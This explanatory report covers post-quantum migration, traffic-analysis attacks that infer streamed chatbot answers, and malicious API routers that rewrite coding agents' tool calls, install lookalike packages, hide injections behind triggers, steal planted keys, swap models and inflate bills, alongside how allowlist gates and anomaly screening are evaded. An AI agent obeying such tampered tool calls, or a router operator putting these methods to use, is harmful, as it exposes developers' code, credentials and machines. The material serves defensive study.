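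The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of cryptographers, saw the work before publication. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the attack exploits the repeating structure that makes ML-KEM efficient. ML-KEM builds its lattice from k blocks of size n. For a fixed k, the attack's running time grows as

n^(O(log n))

If the exponent were exactly log₂ n, doubling n from 256 to 512 would raise the number of steps from 2^64 to 2^81, whereas an attack that takes 2^n steps would go from 2^256 to 2^512. This slow growth makes the result important in theory. But the real exponent also contains a factor that depends on k, and CIRG estimates that even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall far short of what the attack needs against ML-KEM-512, the smallest version. Older attacks need far fewer operations, but still far more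 than anyone can carry out. ML-KEM also keeps n at 256 and gains strength by adding blocks, so its larger versions avoid the increase in n that the new attack handles best.

CIRG expects others to improve the attack soon, but nobody knows whether the improvements will matter at real key sizes. CIRG still recommends migrating, because a quantum computer could break today's elliptic curves with far fewer resources. It also advises choosing the highest security level each application can support. For unstructured lattices, which lack the repeating blocks, Anthropic reported no better attack of any kind.

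### The weaknesses disclosed in December

Two days after the lattice papers, the US Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint statement on AI companies' discoveries about cryptography already in use. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, quote its assurance that these discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography". In its own release that day, the NSA told the owners of national security systems to speed up their migration. Eight technology companies backed the government's call, Paoletto reported in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*.

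Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement on 5 December that the new weaknesses they had discovered are unrelated to the lattice papers. Many people had confused the two announcements, and *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) also urges readers to separate them. The companies disclosed some facts but withheld those an engineer would most want.

| Question | Public answer on 5 December |
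|---|---|
| Who found the weaknesses? | Researchers at Anthropic and at OpenAI, separately, while testing unreleased models |
| When? | "In recent months"; the companies withhold exact dates |
| What do they affect? | The mathematics under some of the cryptography that protects the internet |
| Which algorithms? | Not disclosed |
| Are NIST's post-quantum standards affected? | No |
| Does an attack need a quantum computer? | Not disclosed |
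| What would an attack cost? | Not disclosed |

On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results Anthropic reported, remained confident in its post-quantum standards and wanted organizations to migrate to them faster.

Google's plans for Chrome have encouraged guesses about the missing answers. From 15 March 2027, Chrome will stop trusting certificate authority (CA) keys that use P-256, a widely used elliptic curve, according to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026). Google also urges website operators to move their servers' keys off P-256 and to adopt X25519MLKEM768. It refers to "emerging attacks" but does not claim that anyone has broken P-256. The plan is consistent with a weakness in P-256, but also with general caution about CA keys, where forgery would do the most harm because anyone who could forge a CA's signature could issue a certificate for any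 name.

Operators can act without settling this question. If the undisclosed weakness affects X25519, the ML-KEM half of a hybrid key exchange still protects newly recorded traffic. Signatures are a greater worry than they were in November. They have seemed less urgent because attackers would have to wait for a quantum computer to forge them, but an attack that works on ordinary computers would remove that wait.

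Several deadlines are now earlier. Cloudflare (2026) moved its target for full migration from 2029 to 2027. Let's Encrypt aims to offer quantum-resistant certificates from early February, according to BagheeraAltered's *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won't say where* (2026).

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| From 2027 | New commercial products for US national security systems must be able to support quantum-resistant algorithms |
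| February 2027 | Let's Encrypt aims to offer quantum-resistant certificates |
| 15 March 2027 | Chrome stops trusting CA keys on P-256 |
| First half of 2027 | Anthropic and OpenAI finish moving their own systems, critical ones earlier |
| End of 2027 | Cloudflare finishes its migration |
| 2030 | US national security systems phase out older equipment that cannot support the new algorithms |

A coding agent has its own list of trusted certificate authorities (CAs), so Chrome's decision does not apply to it directly. But CAs will replace their P-256 keys because of that decision, and providers will then install certificates from different chains. A company that has limited its agents to a few CAs, or pinned a provider's key, should update those settings before March, or its agents may fail to connect.

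### Being able to change again

SIKE failed after engineers had tried it on real connections, and the December weaknesses are in algorithms that people have trusted for years. Otto (2026) concludes in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that readiness now depends more on agility, the ability to replace an algorithm quickly, than on faith in any one algorithm. CIRG and the NSA both recommend agility.

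TLS makes switching algorithms fairly easy in principle, because the two sides negotiate their algorithms in every handshake. In practice, an old load balancer may have no software update, or a developer may have hard-coded an algorithm. The NSA therefore recommends starting with an inventory of where an organization uses which algorithms. It also asks for spare memory and processing power, because new algorithms can need more of both. Ristic expects post-quantum signatures, for example, to add more than ten times as much data to the handshake as ML-KEM did. Browser makers plan to reduce that with Merkle Tree Certificates, a new format in which a CA signs certificates in batches and a short proof shows that a given certificate is in a batch.

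Agility also has risks, because each additional algorithm brings more code that may contain mistakes, and operators tend to leave old options switched on for old clients. If a provider adds the hybrid but still accepts X25519 alone, a future attacker can read recordings of the connections that use the old method. The provider should count those connections, warn the customers who make them and set a date for refusing such connections.

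Agility shortens the next migration, which is y in Mosca's terms. It doesn't protect traffic that has already been recorded, so a hospital that needs 40 years of secrecy cannot plan to switch algorithms after a break. It needs a hybrid of two algorithms that would both resist a quantum computer, and in X25519MLKEM768 only ML-KEM-768 would. CIRG wants standards bodies to approve more algorithms based on different mathematics, which would make better combinations possible. Until then, the hospital's safest course is to keep patients' names out of its prompts.

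## What an eavesdropper learns from encrypted traffic

The café owner who recorded the `billing.js` upload can already learn something from it without breaking the encryption, by using *traffic analysis*. This means inferring content from what TLS leaves visible, such as the size, timing and direction of each message. Packt's *Record padding* describes it as one of the oldest attacks on communication.

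An eavesdropper can use traffic analysis to guess the content of encrypted messages without a key or a broken algorithm. The guess may be wrong, whereas decryption yields the exact text. A stronger key exchange does not hinder traffic analysis, so migrating to post-quantum cryptography does not reduce what a provider leaks this way.

### Why a streamed answer reveals the lengths of its words

A TLS 1.3 record consists of a five-byte header, the content, one byte for the content type, optional padding and the tag. The three cipher suites that the IETF specification requires or recommends all have 16-byte tags. The length on the network is therefore

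record length = plaintext + padding + 5 + 1 + 16 = plaintext + padding + 22

If the software adds no padding, an observer can subtract 22 bytes from the size of a record to get the length of the message inside. For a file download, this reveals little more than the file's size. But a service that streams its answer may send a separate message for each token, wrapped in a few JSON fields whose length hardly changes, so any difference in size between two records comes from the lengths of their tokens.

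Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, use the sentence "I have an itchy rash" to explain tokens. With a made-up wrapper of 100 bytes, it would look like this on the network:

| Token (with its leading space) | Characters | Plaintext, bytes | Record, bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | 101 | 123 |
| have | 5 | 105 | 127 |
| an | 3 | 103 | 125 |
| itchy | 6 | 106 | 128 |
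| rash | 5 | 105 | 127 |
| . | 1 | 101 | 123 |

The observer subtracts 122 from each record's size and gets 1, 5, 3, 6, 5, 1. Some services resend the whole answer so far with every new token. For those, the observer subtracts each message's size from the next one's.

The sentence "I need an early meal." has the same pattern, so these numbers alone don't determine what was written. Weiss and colleagues counted 880 English nouns of four letters and 905 of five, which gives "She has a ____ and a _____" almost 800,000 grammatical completions. To guess the right one, an attacker has to know which of them an AI assistant is likely to write.

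### Reconstructing answers in 2024

Weiss and colleagues trained language models to make that choice. Their software split the sequence of lengths into pieces of roughly one sentence each. One model predicted the first sentence, because assistants tend to open in a few standard ways. A second model predicted each later sentence, using the previous prediction as context. Both models learned the target assistant's common phrases from sample answers, which anyone can collect by using the assistant.

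The attack accurately reconstructed 29% of answers and identified the topic of 55%. Weiss and colleagues found the leak in services from OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and many smaller companies, but not in Google's Bard or GitHub Copilot.

Those figures describe services in early 2024. Cloudflare soon added random padding to its AI products, and many APIs now put several tokens into one message, which hides the length of each token. But an eavesdropper can still observe the timing pattern of the messages. Many services use speculative decoding, in which a fast method guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks them all at once. More guesses pass the check when the text is predictable, so predictable text arrives in larger bursts.

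Schneier, in *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs*, collects the abstracts of three papers on such leaks. In one, Carlini and Nasr used timing on open-source systems to tell, for example, medical conversations from coding ones with over 90% precision. Another, *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (2024), tested whether an observer could tell which of 50 known prompts a user had sent. At a low temperature (a setting that makes answers less random), accuracy ranged from 77.6% to 100% across four kinds of speculative decoding, compared with 2% for guessing. Padding every token to the same size did not stop the attack, because an observer could still tell how many tokens were in each burst.

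### Whisper Leak: detecting one topic

An internet provider can look for people asking about a forbidden subject without reconstructing the answers they receive. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested this on 28 commercially available models. They had a language model write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and sent each version 100 times. For comparison, they sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They recorded the sizes and timing of the encrypted records and trained classifiers to separate the two groups, holding out 20 of the 100 versions for testing.

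*Recall* is the share of target conversations that the classifier catches, and *precision* is the share of its alarms that are correct. McDonald and Bar Or summarized both in a score that averages precision over all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and guessing would have scored about 50%. In their results table, 12 of the 28 models exceed 98%, although the figure in the paper's text is 17. The lowest score was 71.2%, for one of Amazon's Nova models. Sizes usually revealed more than timing. For Mistral Large, sizes alone produced a score of 100.0%, and timing alone no more than 64.3%.

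The test was easier than real surveillance in two respects. A hundred ways of asking whether money laundering is illegal will mostly get similar answers, so the classifier may have learned the traffic pattern of one typical reply. A bank's compliance officer who pastes in a suspicious transaction and asks what to do would get a different reply. Most of the Quora questions were also far from the target topic, and other questions about criminal law would have been harder to tell apart from it.

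### One conversation in ten thousand

Such scores come from tests in which about half the conversations are on the target topic. Suppose instead that an internet provider watches a million conversations, of which 100 are about money laundering. Its classifier catches 20% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It finds 20 real cases, but 0.1% of the other 999,900 conversations makes about 1,000 false alarms:

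precision = 20 / (20 + 1,000) ≈ 2%

Even if a classifier caught all 100, ten out of eleven alarms would be false. At 20% recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.002%, or one in 50,000, for half of the alarms to be correct.

McDonald and Bar Or's own estimates for the same ratio, 10,000 unrelated conversations to each target, look far better. For 17 models they give a precision of 100% at 20% recall. However, they projected these figures from their test set, where "100%" means that the classifier raised no false alarm at all. The size of that set can be worked out from other entries in their results. Several models have a precision of 10.5% at 50% recall, which fits exactly one false alarm among about 2,343 unrelated conversations, a fifth of the Quora questions:

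0.5 / (0.5 + 10,000 / 2,343) ≈ 10.5%

A single mistake would thus lower the figure from 100% to 10.5%. A classifier with a true false-positive rate of 0.1% would still have about one chance in ten of making no mistakes in 2,343 tries. Seventeen models without a mistake are better evidence than one, and some of the true rates are probably well below 0.1%. But the test is too small to show that any of them is as low as 0.002%. Microsoft, where both researchers work, told the public that such an attacker would face "no false alarms", and added further down that the figures are projections limited by the amount of data.

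An attack with 2% precision can still do harm. A government could use it to pick 1,020 people out of a million for closer surveillance, 1,000 of them wrongly. An observer may also already know something about the target. If the café owner knows that a customer is a defence lawyer, and that one in five of the lawyer's conversations concerns money laundering, about 98% of the same classifier's alarms would be correct. McDonald and Bar Or note that several alarms about one person raise an attacker's confidence. In an extended test on one model, their classifiers kept improving as they collected more traffic.

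### NetEcho: recovering the conversation

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *NETECHO*, tried to recover both sides of a conversation, including the prompt. Their attacker is someone who can use the same application as the victim, such as a curious colleague. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker sends thousands of prompts to the application and saves each conversation with its traffic pattern.
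2. A trained model compares the victim's traffic with the saved patterns and picks out the most similar conversations.
3. A language model on the attacker's machine writes an answer in the manner of those conversations. Software makes each token, or each group of tokens, fit the length in the victim's traffic.
4. A second model guesses which prompts could have led to that answer. The attacker sends them to the application, compares the new traffic with the victim's and repeats the process, up to three times.

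Zhang and colleagues attacked 1,200 conversations about medical diagnoses and legal clauses, spending $55 on API fees and using a few hundred hours of GPU time. They counted an attack as successful if the recovered text was on average at least 50% similar to the original, and reported success in 95% of cases.

That threshold is generous, particularly for the medical prompts, which all followed one template. The saved prompts from step 2 were therefore already 94% similar in meaning to the victim's before the attack reconstructed anything, and the reconstructed prompts were 94% to 96% similar. Most of that similarity comes from the template and reveals little about the individual patient.

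The legal answers are stronger evidence. Their character-by-character similarity to the original rose from 42% to 90% for DeepSeek's chatbot and to 86% for a chatbot built on GPT-4o, but only to 49% through GPT-4o's API. The chatbots sent one token per message, while the API nearly always sent two, which removed most of the attack's gain.

The chatbot built on GPT-4o used the same API. A company had bought access to the model and offered it through its own website, which sent the text to the user one token at a time. Any padding or grouping the provider adds covers only the connection to the company's server. Zhang and colleagues examined seven common arrangements and found full protection in only one, the chatbots that large providers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic host themselves.

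### The 2026 benchmark

These attacks are hard to compare because each used its own data. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) provides a common set of recordings, covering 60,000 exchanges made by sending 60 prompts 100 times each to each of 10 models. The set also includes recordings of the encrypted traffic between a model and several AI agents working together on a task.

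| What the observer infers | Choices | Guessing | Result in the abstract | Result in the detailed analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which model is answering | 10 | 10% | 97.7% | 95.7% |
| Category of the prompt | 6 | 16.7% | 76.7% | 67.4%, from the answer alone |
| Task of a group of agents | 10 | 10% | Up to 90.7% | 85.3% to 86.0% |

All of these are well above chance, but the conditions favoured the attacker. The classifier chose from a fixed list of categories, and every recording belonged to one of them. Real traffic includes many conversations that fit no category, and the classifier would assign each of them to one anyway. Each category also contained only ten prompts. Repeating a prompt a hundred times shows how much its answers vary, but not how much coding questions, for example, differ from one another.

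Pouryousef and colleagues ran the models on their own server, although the paper's title refers to cloud services. The models were small, with roughly 3 to 15 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and all the agents used the same 3-billion-parameter model. A commercial service has queues and a changing load, which would make the timing noisier. The paper also gives two totals for the multi-agent runs, 2,838 in the abstract and 3,970 in the description of the data, so it is hard to tell which runs each result is based on.

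The benchmark is more useful for showing which features of the traffic reveal the model. *Bursts*, which are unbroken runs of packets in one direction, identified the model with 94.2% accuracy on their own. Removing either all the timing features or all the packet-size features barely changed the accuracy, because the bursts carried much the same information. A defence that disguises only timing or only packet sizes may therefore achieve little.

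Agents also reveal information through their regular traffic patterns. From the traffic of one agent in a group, the classifier identified the group's task in 66.5% or 78.0% of cases, depending on how the agents were organized. The developer's coding agent routinely sends a large request and receives a short answer, after which the laptop connects to the npm registry. Since npm packages are public, an observer could download the popular ones and compare their sizes with what the laptop fetched, and might well conclude that it was `lodash`.

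### Padding, batching and waiting

TLS 1.3 has its own padding, a run of zeros that the sender encrypts along with the content. The software sets the amount, and a poor choice gives no protection. Jeliński (2022), in *TLS1.3 record padding*, noticed that Java's TLS library was adding exactly 16 zeros to every record, which an observer can subtract as easily as the 22 bytes. The Linux kernel's TLS code still had no support for record padding in March 2026, when Mallawa (2026), in *net/tls_sw*, proposed adding it.

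Padding to a fixed size works better. If the service in the itchy-rash example rounded each message up to 128 bytes, all six records would be 150 bytes long, which would hide the word lengths. Total traffic would grow by about 20%, from 753 bytes to 900. The observer would still see six messages and the gaps between them. Hiding the bursts of speculative decoding as well adds much more traffic, because every message has to be as large as the largest possible burst. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* puts the increase in message size at over 200 times.

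Most AI providers that pad their messages put random filler in the JSON. OpenAI adds an `obfuscation` field containing random text of varying length to each message of a streamed answer. Random filler hides the lengths of single words better than the total length of an answer. If a service adds between 0 and 15 random bytes to each of 500 messages, an observer can subtract the average of 7.5 bytes per message and usually estimate the length of the whole answer to within about 200 characters.

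*Batching* means collecting several tokens before sending them. At 20 milliseconds per token, a service that sends five at a time updates the screen every tenth of a second, which few readers would mind. Google, Anthropic and Alibaba were already batching when McDonald and Bar Or ran their tests, probably to reduce the number of messages rather than for privacy. A third method is to mix dummy messages into the stream. McDonald and Bar Or measured all three on GPT-4o mini, which they chose because it was unusually hard to protect:

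| Defence | Detection score before and after | Cost | Still visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random filler in each message | 97.5% → 92.9% | Slightly larger messages | Timing, number of messages, approximate total length |
| Batches of five tokens | 98.2% → 94.8% | Text appears in small jumps | Length and timing of each batch |
| Dummy messages | 98.1% → 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic | A blurred version of sizes and timing |

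For most other models tested, batches of five or more removed most of the risk. The drops in the table look small beside Microsoft's statement that its filler makes the attack impractical, but base rates explain much of the difference. In the main experiment, the attack on the Microsoft-hosted version of GPT-4o mini scored 93.4% without filler. At one target in 10,000 and 10% recall, its projected precision was 2.3%, or about 43 alarms for each correct one. The filler leaves an attacker in roughly that position, at least until someone trains a better classifier.

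Filler also protects less when a model produces a varying number of tokens at each step. When Zhang and colleagues ignored message lengths and used only the number of tokens in each group, they identified which of ten topics a GPT-4o conversation was about only about 11% of the time, where guessing gives 10%. For DeepSeek's models, whose token count varies from step to step, they were still right between 54% and 73% of the time. Adding up to 20% more messages as dummies lowered accuracy by only about two percentage points on average. Accuracy dropped sharply in every test only when there were as many dummy messages as real ones.

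OpenAI and xAI deployed protections in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, according to McDonald and Bar Or. Other providers declined or never replied. Zhang and colleagues wrote at about the same time that, as far as they knew, only Cloudflare padded its API traffic, which conflicts with Microsoft's account of OpenAI's new field. A customer can check whether a particular service pads its traffic by looking for a field of random text in the raw stream. This check needs to be done where the stream reaches the laptop, because a router or website along the way may have dropped the field.

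The simplest defence is not to stream. If the service sends the whole answer at once, the observer learns only its total length and how long it took. These can still reveal the language of a translation, for example, since some languages need more tokens than others. A person reading the screen also has to wait longer for the first words. A 1,000-token answer that would start after half a second and stream at 20 milliseconds per token instead appears all at once after 20.5 seconds. The delay affects a coding agent much less, because it cannot run `npm install lodash` until it has the complete command. For agents that handle sensitive work, turning streaming off is probably the best choice, provided that no gateway on the path closes connections that stay idle for that long.

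### The name and address of the server

Before any of this traffic flows, the laptop has usually revealed which server it is contacting. The ClientHello contains the server's name in readable form so that a machine hosting many websites can present the right certificate. An observer who sees the name of an AI provider, or of a chatbot for people with a particular illness, may learn enough from the name alone, without using a classifier.

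Encrypted Client Hello (ECH), which became an internet standard in March 2026, hides that name. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The company that hosts the sites publishes a public key, normally through DNS. The client writes two ClientHello messages, an inner one with the real name and an outer one with a name that all the sites share. It encrypts the inner message with the public key and places it inside the outer one. If the server can decrypt the inner message, the handshake continues with it. If it can't, for instance because the key is out of date, the client sends no application data on that connection and may try again with a newer key.

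With Encrypted Client Hello (ECH), an observer learns which hosting company the client contacted, but not which of its sites. The protection is stronger when more sites share an address. ECH helps a clinic's chatbot that shares its address with thousands of other sites, but it does almost nothing for an AI provider that has addresses to itself, because the IP address on every packet identifies the provider. ECH also requires encrypted DNS, since an ordinary DNS lookup reveals the site's name. It doesn't change the size or timing of the traffic that follows, so an observer may still be able to identify the chatbot if it is the only site at its address that streams text in small pieces.

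Microsoft also suggests a virtual private network (VPN), which sends all of a laptop's traffic through one encrypted connection to another company. The café owner then sees only the VPN's address. The VPN company sees the provider's address and the same sizes and timing that the café owner would have seen, so the VPN mainly changes who can observe the traffic.

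## Where the encrypted connection ends: gateways, routers and relays

The VPN company in the last example cannot read the contents of the developer's traffic, because the TLS connection to the provider passes through its machines still encrypted. A router decrypts the traffic, so the connection's protection ends there, at the point of TLS termination.

Protection that stops at each such machine and starts again on the next connection is *hop-by-hop*. *End-to-end* protection would cover the message itself from the laptop to the provider, whichever machines carried it. *HTTP Message Signatures* (Backman, Richer and Sporny, 2024), an internet standard for signing web messages, gives two common cases where TLS cannot provide end-to-end protection: a gateway in front of the application and an inspection appliance in front of the client.

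### Two valid connections

Suppose the developer changes the agent's base URL, the address to which it sends model requests, to `router.example`.

1. The laptop completes a TLS handshake with the router. The certificate is valid for `router.example`, so every check passes.
2. The router decrypts the request and can read `billing.js`. It replaces the developer's key, which the router issued, with a key for the provider.
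3. The router opens its own TLS connection to the provider, checks the provider's certificate and forwards the request.
4. The answer comes back with the command `npm install lodash`. Its tag is correct, and the router decrypts it.
5. The router encrypts an answer for the laptop with the keys the two of them share.

Step 5 does not require that answer to be the provider's. The café attacker who changed `lodash` to `lodosh` failed because they could not compute a matching tag. If the router makes the same change, its TLS software computes a correct tag for `lodosh`, and the laptop accepts it. Stricter TLS settings don't prevent this. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a blog post on router security, points out that mutual TLS or a pinned key would only confirm that the laptop had reached the router it asked for.

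Routers can also forward requests to other routers. The post repeats an example in which a developer buys access from a reseller on Taobao, a Chinese marketplace. The reseller gets its keys from an aggregator, which sends requests through OpenRouter, a large routing service, to the company that hosts the model. Each of them can read and change all the traffic, but the developer chose only the reseller and cannot see the others.

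### Three machines that decrypt a request

| | Provider's gateway | Company's inspection proxy | Third-party router |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the agent connects to | Provider's | Provider's | Router's |
| Why the agent accepts the certificate | A public authority signed it | The company added its own authority to the laptop | A public authority signed it |
| Who gains access to the plaintext | Nobody new, if the provider runs the gateway | The employer | The router's operator and any routers behind it |
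| Whom the customer can hold to account | The provider, under a contract | Its own staff | Perhaps an anonymous seller |

The provider's gateway adds the least risk, because the provider has to read the prompt anyway to run the model.

To inspect its staff's traffic, a company first adds its own certificate authority to every laptop's root store. When an agent on a laptop connects to the AI provider, the company's proxy answers in the provider's place, using a certificate it has just made for the provider's name. The proxy decrypts the request, checks it and sends it to the provider over a second connection. It can therefore stop an agent from uploading a file such as `billing.js` to a service the company has not approved. A developer can detect the proxy by checking the certificate's issuer, which will be the company's authority.

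Inspection also creates two security risks. The laptop no longer sees the provider's real certificate, so it depends on the proxy to check that certificate. If the proxy skips the check, an attacker posing as the provider can read every employee's traffic. A thief who steals the private key of the company's certificate authority can impersonate any website to the employees' laptops. A company that doesn't need to read its model traffic can exempt the provider's address from inspection.

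A valid certificate doesn't show that a third-party router is honest, so the customer has to decide whether to trust its operator. A large cloud company that resells models under contract has the same technical access to the traffic as an anonymous seller, but it has much more to lose by being dishonest.

### What 428 routers did

Liu and colleagues bought access to 28 routers from the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from shops hosted by Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. They registered an account with each and connected a coding agent running in an isolated sandbox. The agent worked on tasks that involve shell commands and package installation. They ran every tool call that came back and watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and processes. They counted a router as malicious only if it had rewritten a tool call into a command or dependency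 that an attacker controlled.

They also exposed canary credentials to the routers as bait. These were working keys for AWS, Amazon's cloud service, and the private key of a small cryptocurrency wallet. Nobody had a legitimate reason to use them, so any use revealed a theft.

| Behaviour | 28 paid routers | 400 free routers |
|---|---|---|
| Injected malicious code into a tool call | 1 | 8 |
| Hid the injection behind a trigger | 0 | 2 |
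| Used a planted AWS key | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied the planted wallet, which held under $50 | 0 | 1 |

One of the two routers with triggers did nothing malicious for the first 50 requests. The other injected code only if the agent was running commands without asking for approval and the project was in Rust or Go. A customer who tested either router with ten requests would have found nothing wrong.

Liu and colleagues found nine malicious routers among the 428 they tested, or 2.1%, but this rate can't be applied to routers in general. Most of the sample came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and most of the free routers ran one of two open-source templates. The study did not test routers sold to large companies, or well-known services such as OpenRouter. The true rate among the tested routers may be higher, since some may have had triggers that the tests didn't set off. The paid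 group is also too small to compare with the free one. Even in a random sample, one malicious router in 28 would be consistent with a true rate from about 0.1% to 18%. The study also counts routers rather than requests, and one malicious router with many customers could do more harm than eight with few.

Honest operators can expose their customers too. The leaked OpenAI key used to generate 100 million tokens came from another experiment, in which Liu and colleagues posted it in forums and chat groups popular with router operators. Traffic using the key included more than seven sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The researchers could not always tell whether a router operator or someone else had used the key.

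Researchers also set up poorly secured routers as decoys on 20 domains and 20 IP addresses. These drew more than 40,000 unauthorized access attempts, according to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*, and then became part of other people's active routes. The decoys processed about two billion tokens, and the traffic exposed 99 credentials and 440 Codex sessions from 398 projects or machines. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was running commands without asking for approval. Whoever controlled a decoy could have run code on the developers' machines, even though the developers had probably never heard of the decoys.

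### What a changed answer does to an agent

Fu and colleagues tested what happens once a malicious tool call reaches the laptop. They wrote 400 such calls and inserted each into recordings of three bug-fixing tasks, for 1,200 runs per setting. With their built-in protections, Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode blocked none of the malicious calls.

Even Claude Code's plan mode, meant to be read-only, let the calls through. In that mode the model is instructed not to change anything, but the instruction has no effect on a call that the router adds afterwards. Some agents ask a second model to review risky commands, but the review request went through the same router. Fu and colleagues left out settings in which a person approves each command, so the result applies to agents that run largely unattended. Across four models, the attacks lowered the agent's completion rate on its real task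 by only 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points, so many developers would have had little reason to suspect anything.

A router can also change the code a model writes, which can be harder to notice than a strange package name in a command. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rewriting the Response Path*. In one test, Claude Code was fixing a bug in Django, a Python web framework. The model's code contained `conditional_escape(value)`, which makes text from visitors harmless before the site displays it. The router replaced this with `mark_safe(value)`, which tells Django to display the text as it is. An attacker could then post a script that runs in other visitors' browsers. All the unit tests passed, and the agent reported that it had verified the fix.

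On a larger set of Django bugs, 69.0% of the tampered patches contained the security weakness being tested for, compared with 10.5% of untouched ones. Luo and colleagues describe these in their introduction as cases where the public tests still passed. That cannot be true of all of them, because only 51.7% of the tampered patches passed. The result is clearer on APPS, a collection of programming exercises, where 62.4% of the tampered solutions passed their tests, close to the 65.4% for untouched ones. Almost all the tampered solutions that passed contained the weakness. Passing tests are therefore poor evidence that nobody has changed the code, unless the tests also check security.

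### Answers and bills that don't match the provider's

A router's operator can also cheat customers without attacking their machines, for example by sending requests to a cheaper model than the one they paid for. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 such routers, which they call relays, that offered GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. For each model, they chose 25 questions that it usually got right and that at least two cheaper models usually got wrong. They asked each question five times and compared the scores with those from the official API.

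Seven of the ten relays that undercut official prices gave significantly different answers for at least one model, as did two of the ten that charged the same or more. If price made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise about 7% of the time, so the link between low prices and different answers is suggestive but unproven. Some differences were very large. One cheap relay's "Claude Opus 5" got 41% of its answers right, compared with 100% for the official model, and did about as badly when Wu and colleagues retested it.

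A relay can score low without swapping the model, since it may have changed the settings or added its own instructions. A dishonest relay can also score well. Wu and colleagues simulated relays that replaced a quarter of the official answers with those of a cheaper model. Their test always detected Claude Haiku 4.5 replacing Opus, but it detected GPT-6 Luna replacing Astra only 4% of the time. When they repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, seven of 35 combinations of relay and model moved into or out of the suspicious group.

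For identical requests, five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did. At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, this would add between 2 and 30 cents to each request, and a coding agent may send hundreds a day. Wu and colleagues could check account balances at six services, all of which charged exactly the listed price for the tokens they reported. One of the six reported extra tokens, but a customer who checked its bill against the price list would find no error. The extra tokens might come from a hidden prompt that the relay adds, or the relay might report a false number.

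Four relays also returned tool calls in the first round even though the request had turned tools off. An agent should refuse any tool call it did not allow.

Wu and colleagues found no confirmed malicious injection in 3,332 responses. This doesn't conflict with the nine routers that Liu and colleagues caught injecting code. If 2.1% of all routers did so, a random sample of 20 would include no such router about 65% of the time. The requests Wu and colleagues sent were also single questions, and nobody ran the commands, so they might not have set off a trigger meant for working agents.

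Substituted models can also distort research. Guan cites an earlier audit that found 17 unofficial APIs used in 187 research papers. In that audit, 45.83% of the endpoints checked failed a test of the model's identity. The audit examined only three of the services in depth, so this percentage is weak evidence about the other 14. Still, some of the papers may have reported results for the wrong model.

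### Connecting directly, and why people use routers anyway

Connecting directly to the provider removes the third-party router and all of these risks. To do this, the developer sets the base URL back to the provider's address and checks that no environment variable or project file overrides it. TLS then protects the request as far as the provider's gateway, or the company's proxy if there is one.

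Routers do meet real needs. Besides providing a single key and bill, a router can cap a company's spending and switch to another provider when one fails. Some people also use routers because they live where a provider does not sell access. Many applications support routers. Luo and colleagues looked at 25 popular interactive applications that could sensibly offer a custom endpoint or let users supply their own key, and 23 did.

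A company can meet most of these needs without giving a third party the plaintext. Its own staff can run a gateway that holds the provider keys, sets each team's budget and connects directly to two providers in case one fails. The gateway becomes an attractive target, as shown by the March 2026 compromise of LiteLLM, a popular open-source gateway, but the company can decide who has access to it and when to update it.

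Discounts and access from restricted regions are harder to replace, and the people who want them are the most likely customers of the resellers that Liu and colleagues tested. These customers can limit the damage by sending only public code through the router and approving every command themselves. A discount is rarely worth the risk of sending private code through it.

### Checks on the developer's machine

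A client that has to use a router can refuse dangerous tool calls. Liu and colleagues tested a gate that blocks shell commands if they download from an unlisted domain or install an unlisted package. It stopped all 1,000 malicious commands in an artificial test set and wrongly blocked 1% of the harmless ones. A list of domains isn't enough on its own, because a lookalike package such as `lodosh` would come from the same npm registry as `lodash`.

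Attackers who know about the gate can avoid it by hosting their code on a permitted domain, or by planting a script first and running it later with an innocent-looking command. The gate stopped no such attacks in a simple test. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, a similar allowlist stopped only 31% to 44% of attacks. The results probably differ because the studies used different attacks. Liu and colleagues' samples were downloads and installations, which the gate checks for. A quarter of Fu and colleagues' samples instead planted bugs in code, and a list of packages would not catch a bug such as a change to `mark_safe`.

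Mistakes in setting up the gate can also disable it. In Claude Code, a developer can write it as a hook, a script that runs before each tool call. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* warns that Claude Code doesn't block the call if the hook crashes or takes too long, and that a mistyped file path silently turns the hook off. The developer should try a forbidden command to make sure the hook refuses it.

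Anomaly screening scores each tool call for suspicious features, such as risky shell patterns or random-looking text. In Liu and colleagues' test, it flagged 89% of plain injections but only 50% of swapped package names. It also flagged 6.7% of harmless calls, which is about 13 false alarms a day for an agent that makes 200 calls daily, and a busy developer will soon start to ignore them. With a stricter threshold that flagged only 1% of harmless calls, it caught 43.5% of plain injections and almost no swapped packages. Screening does even worse on changes to code. The best detector in Luo and colleagues' tests caught 30% of the tampered APPS solutions and 9% of the tampered Django patches.

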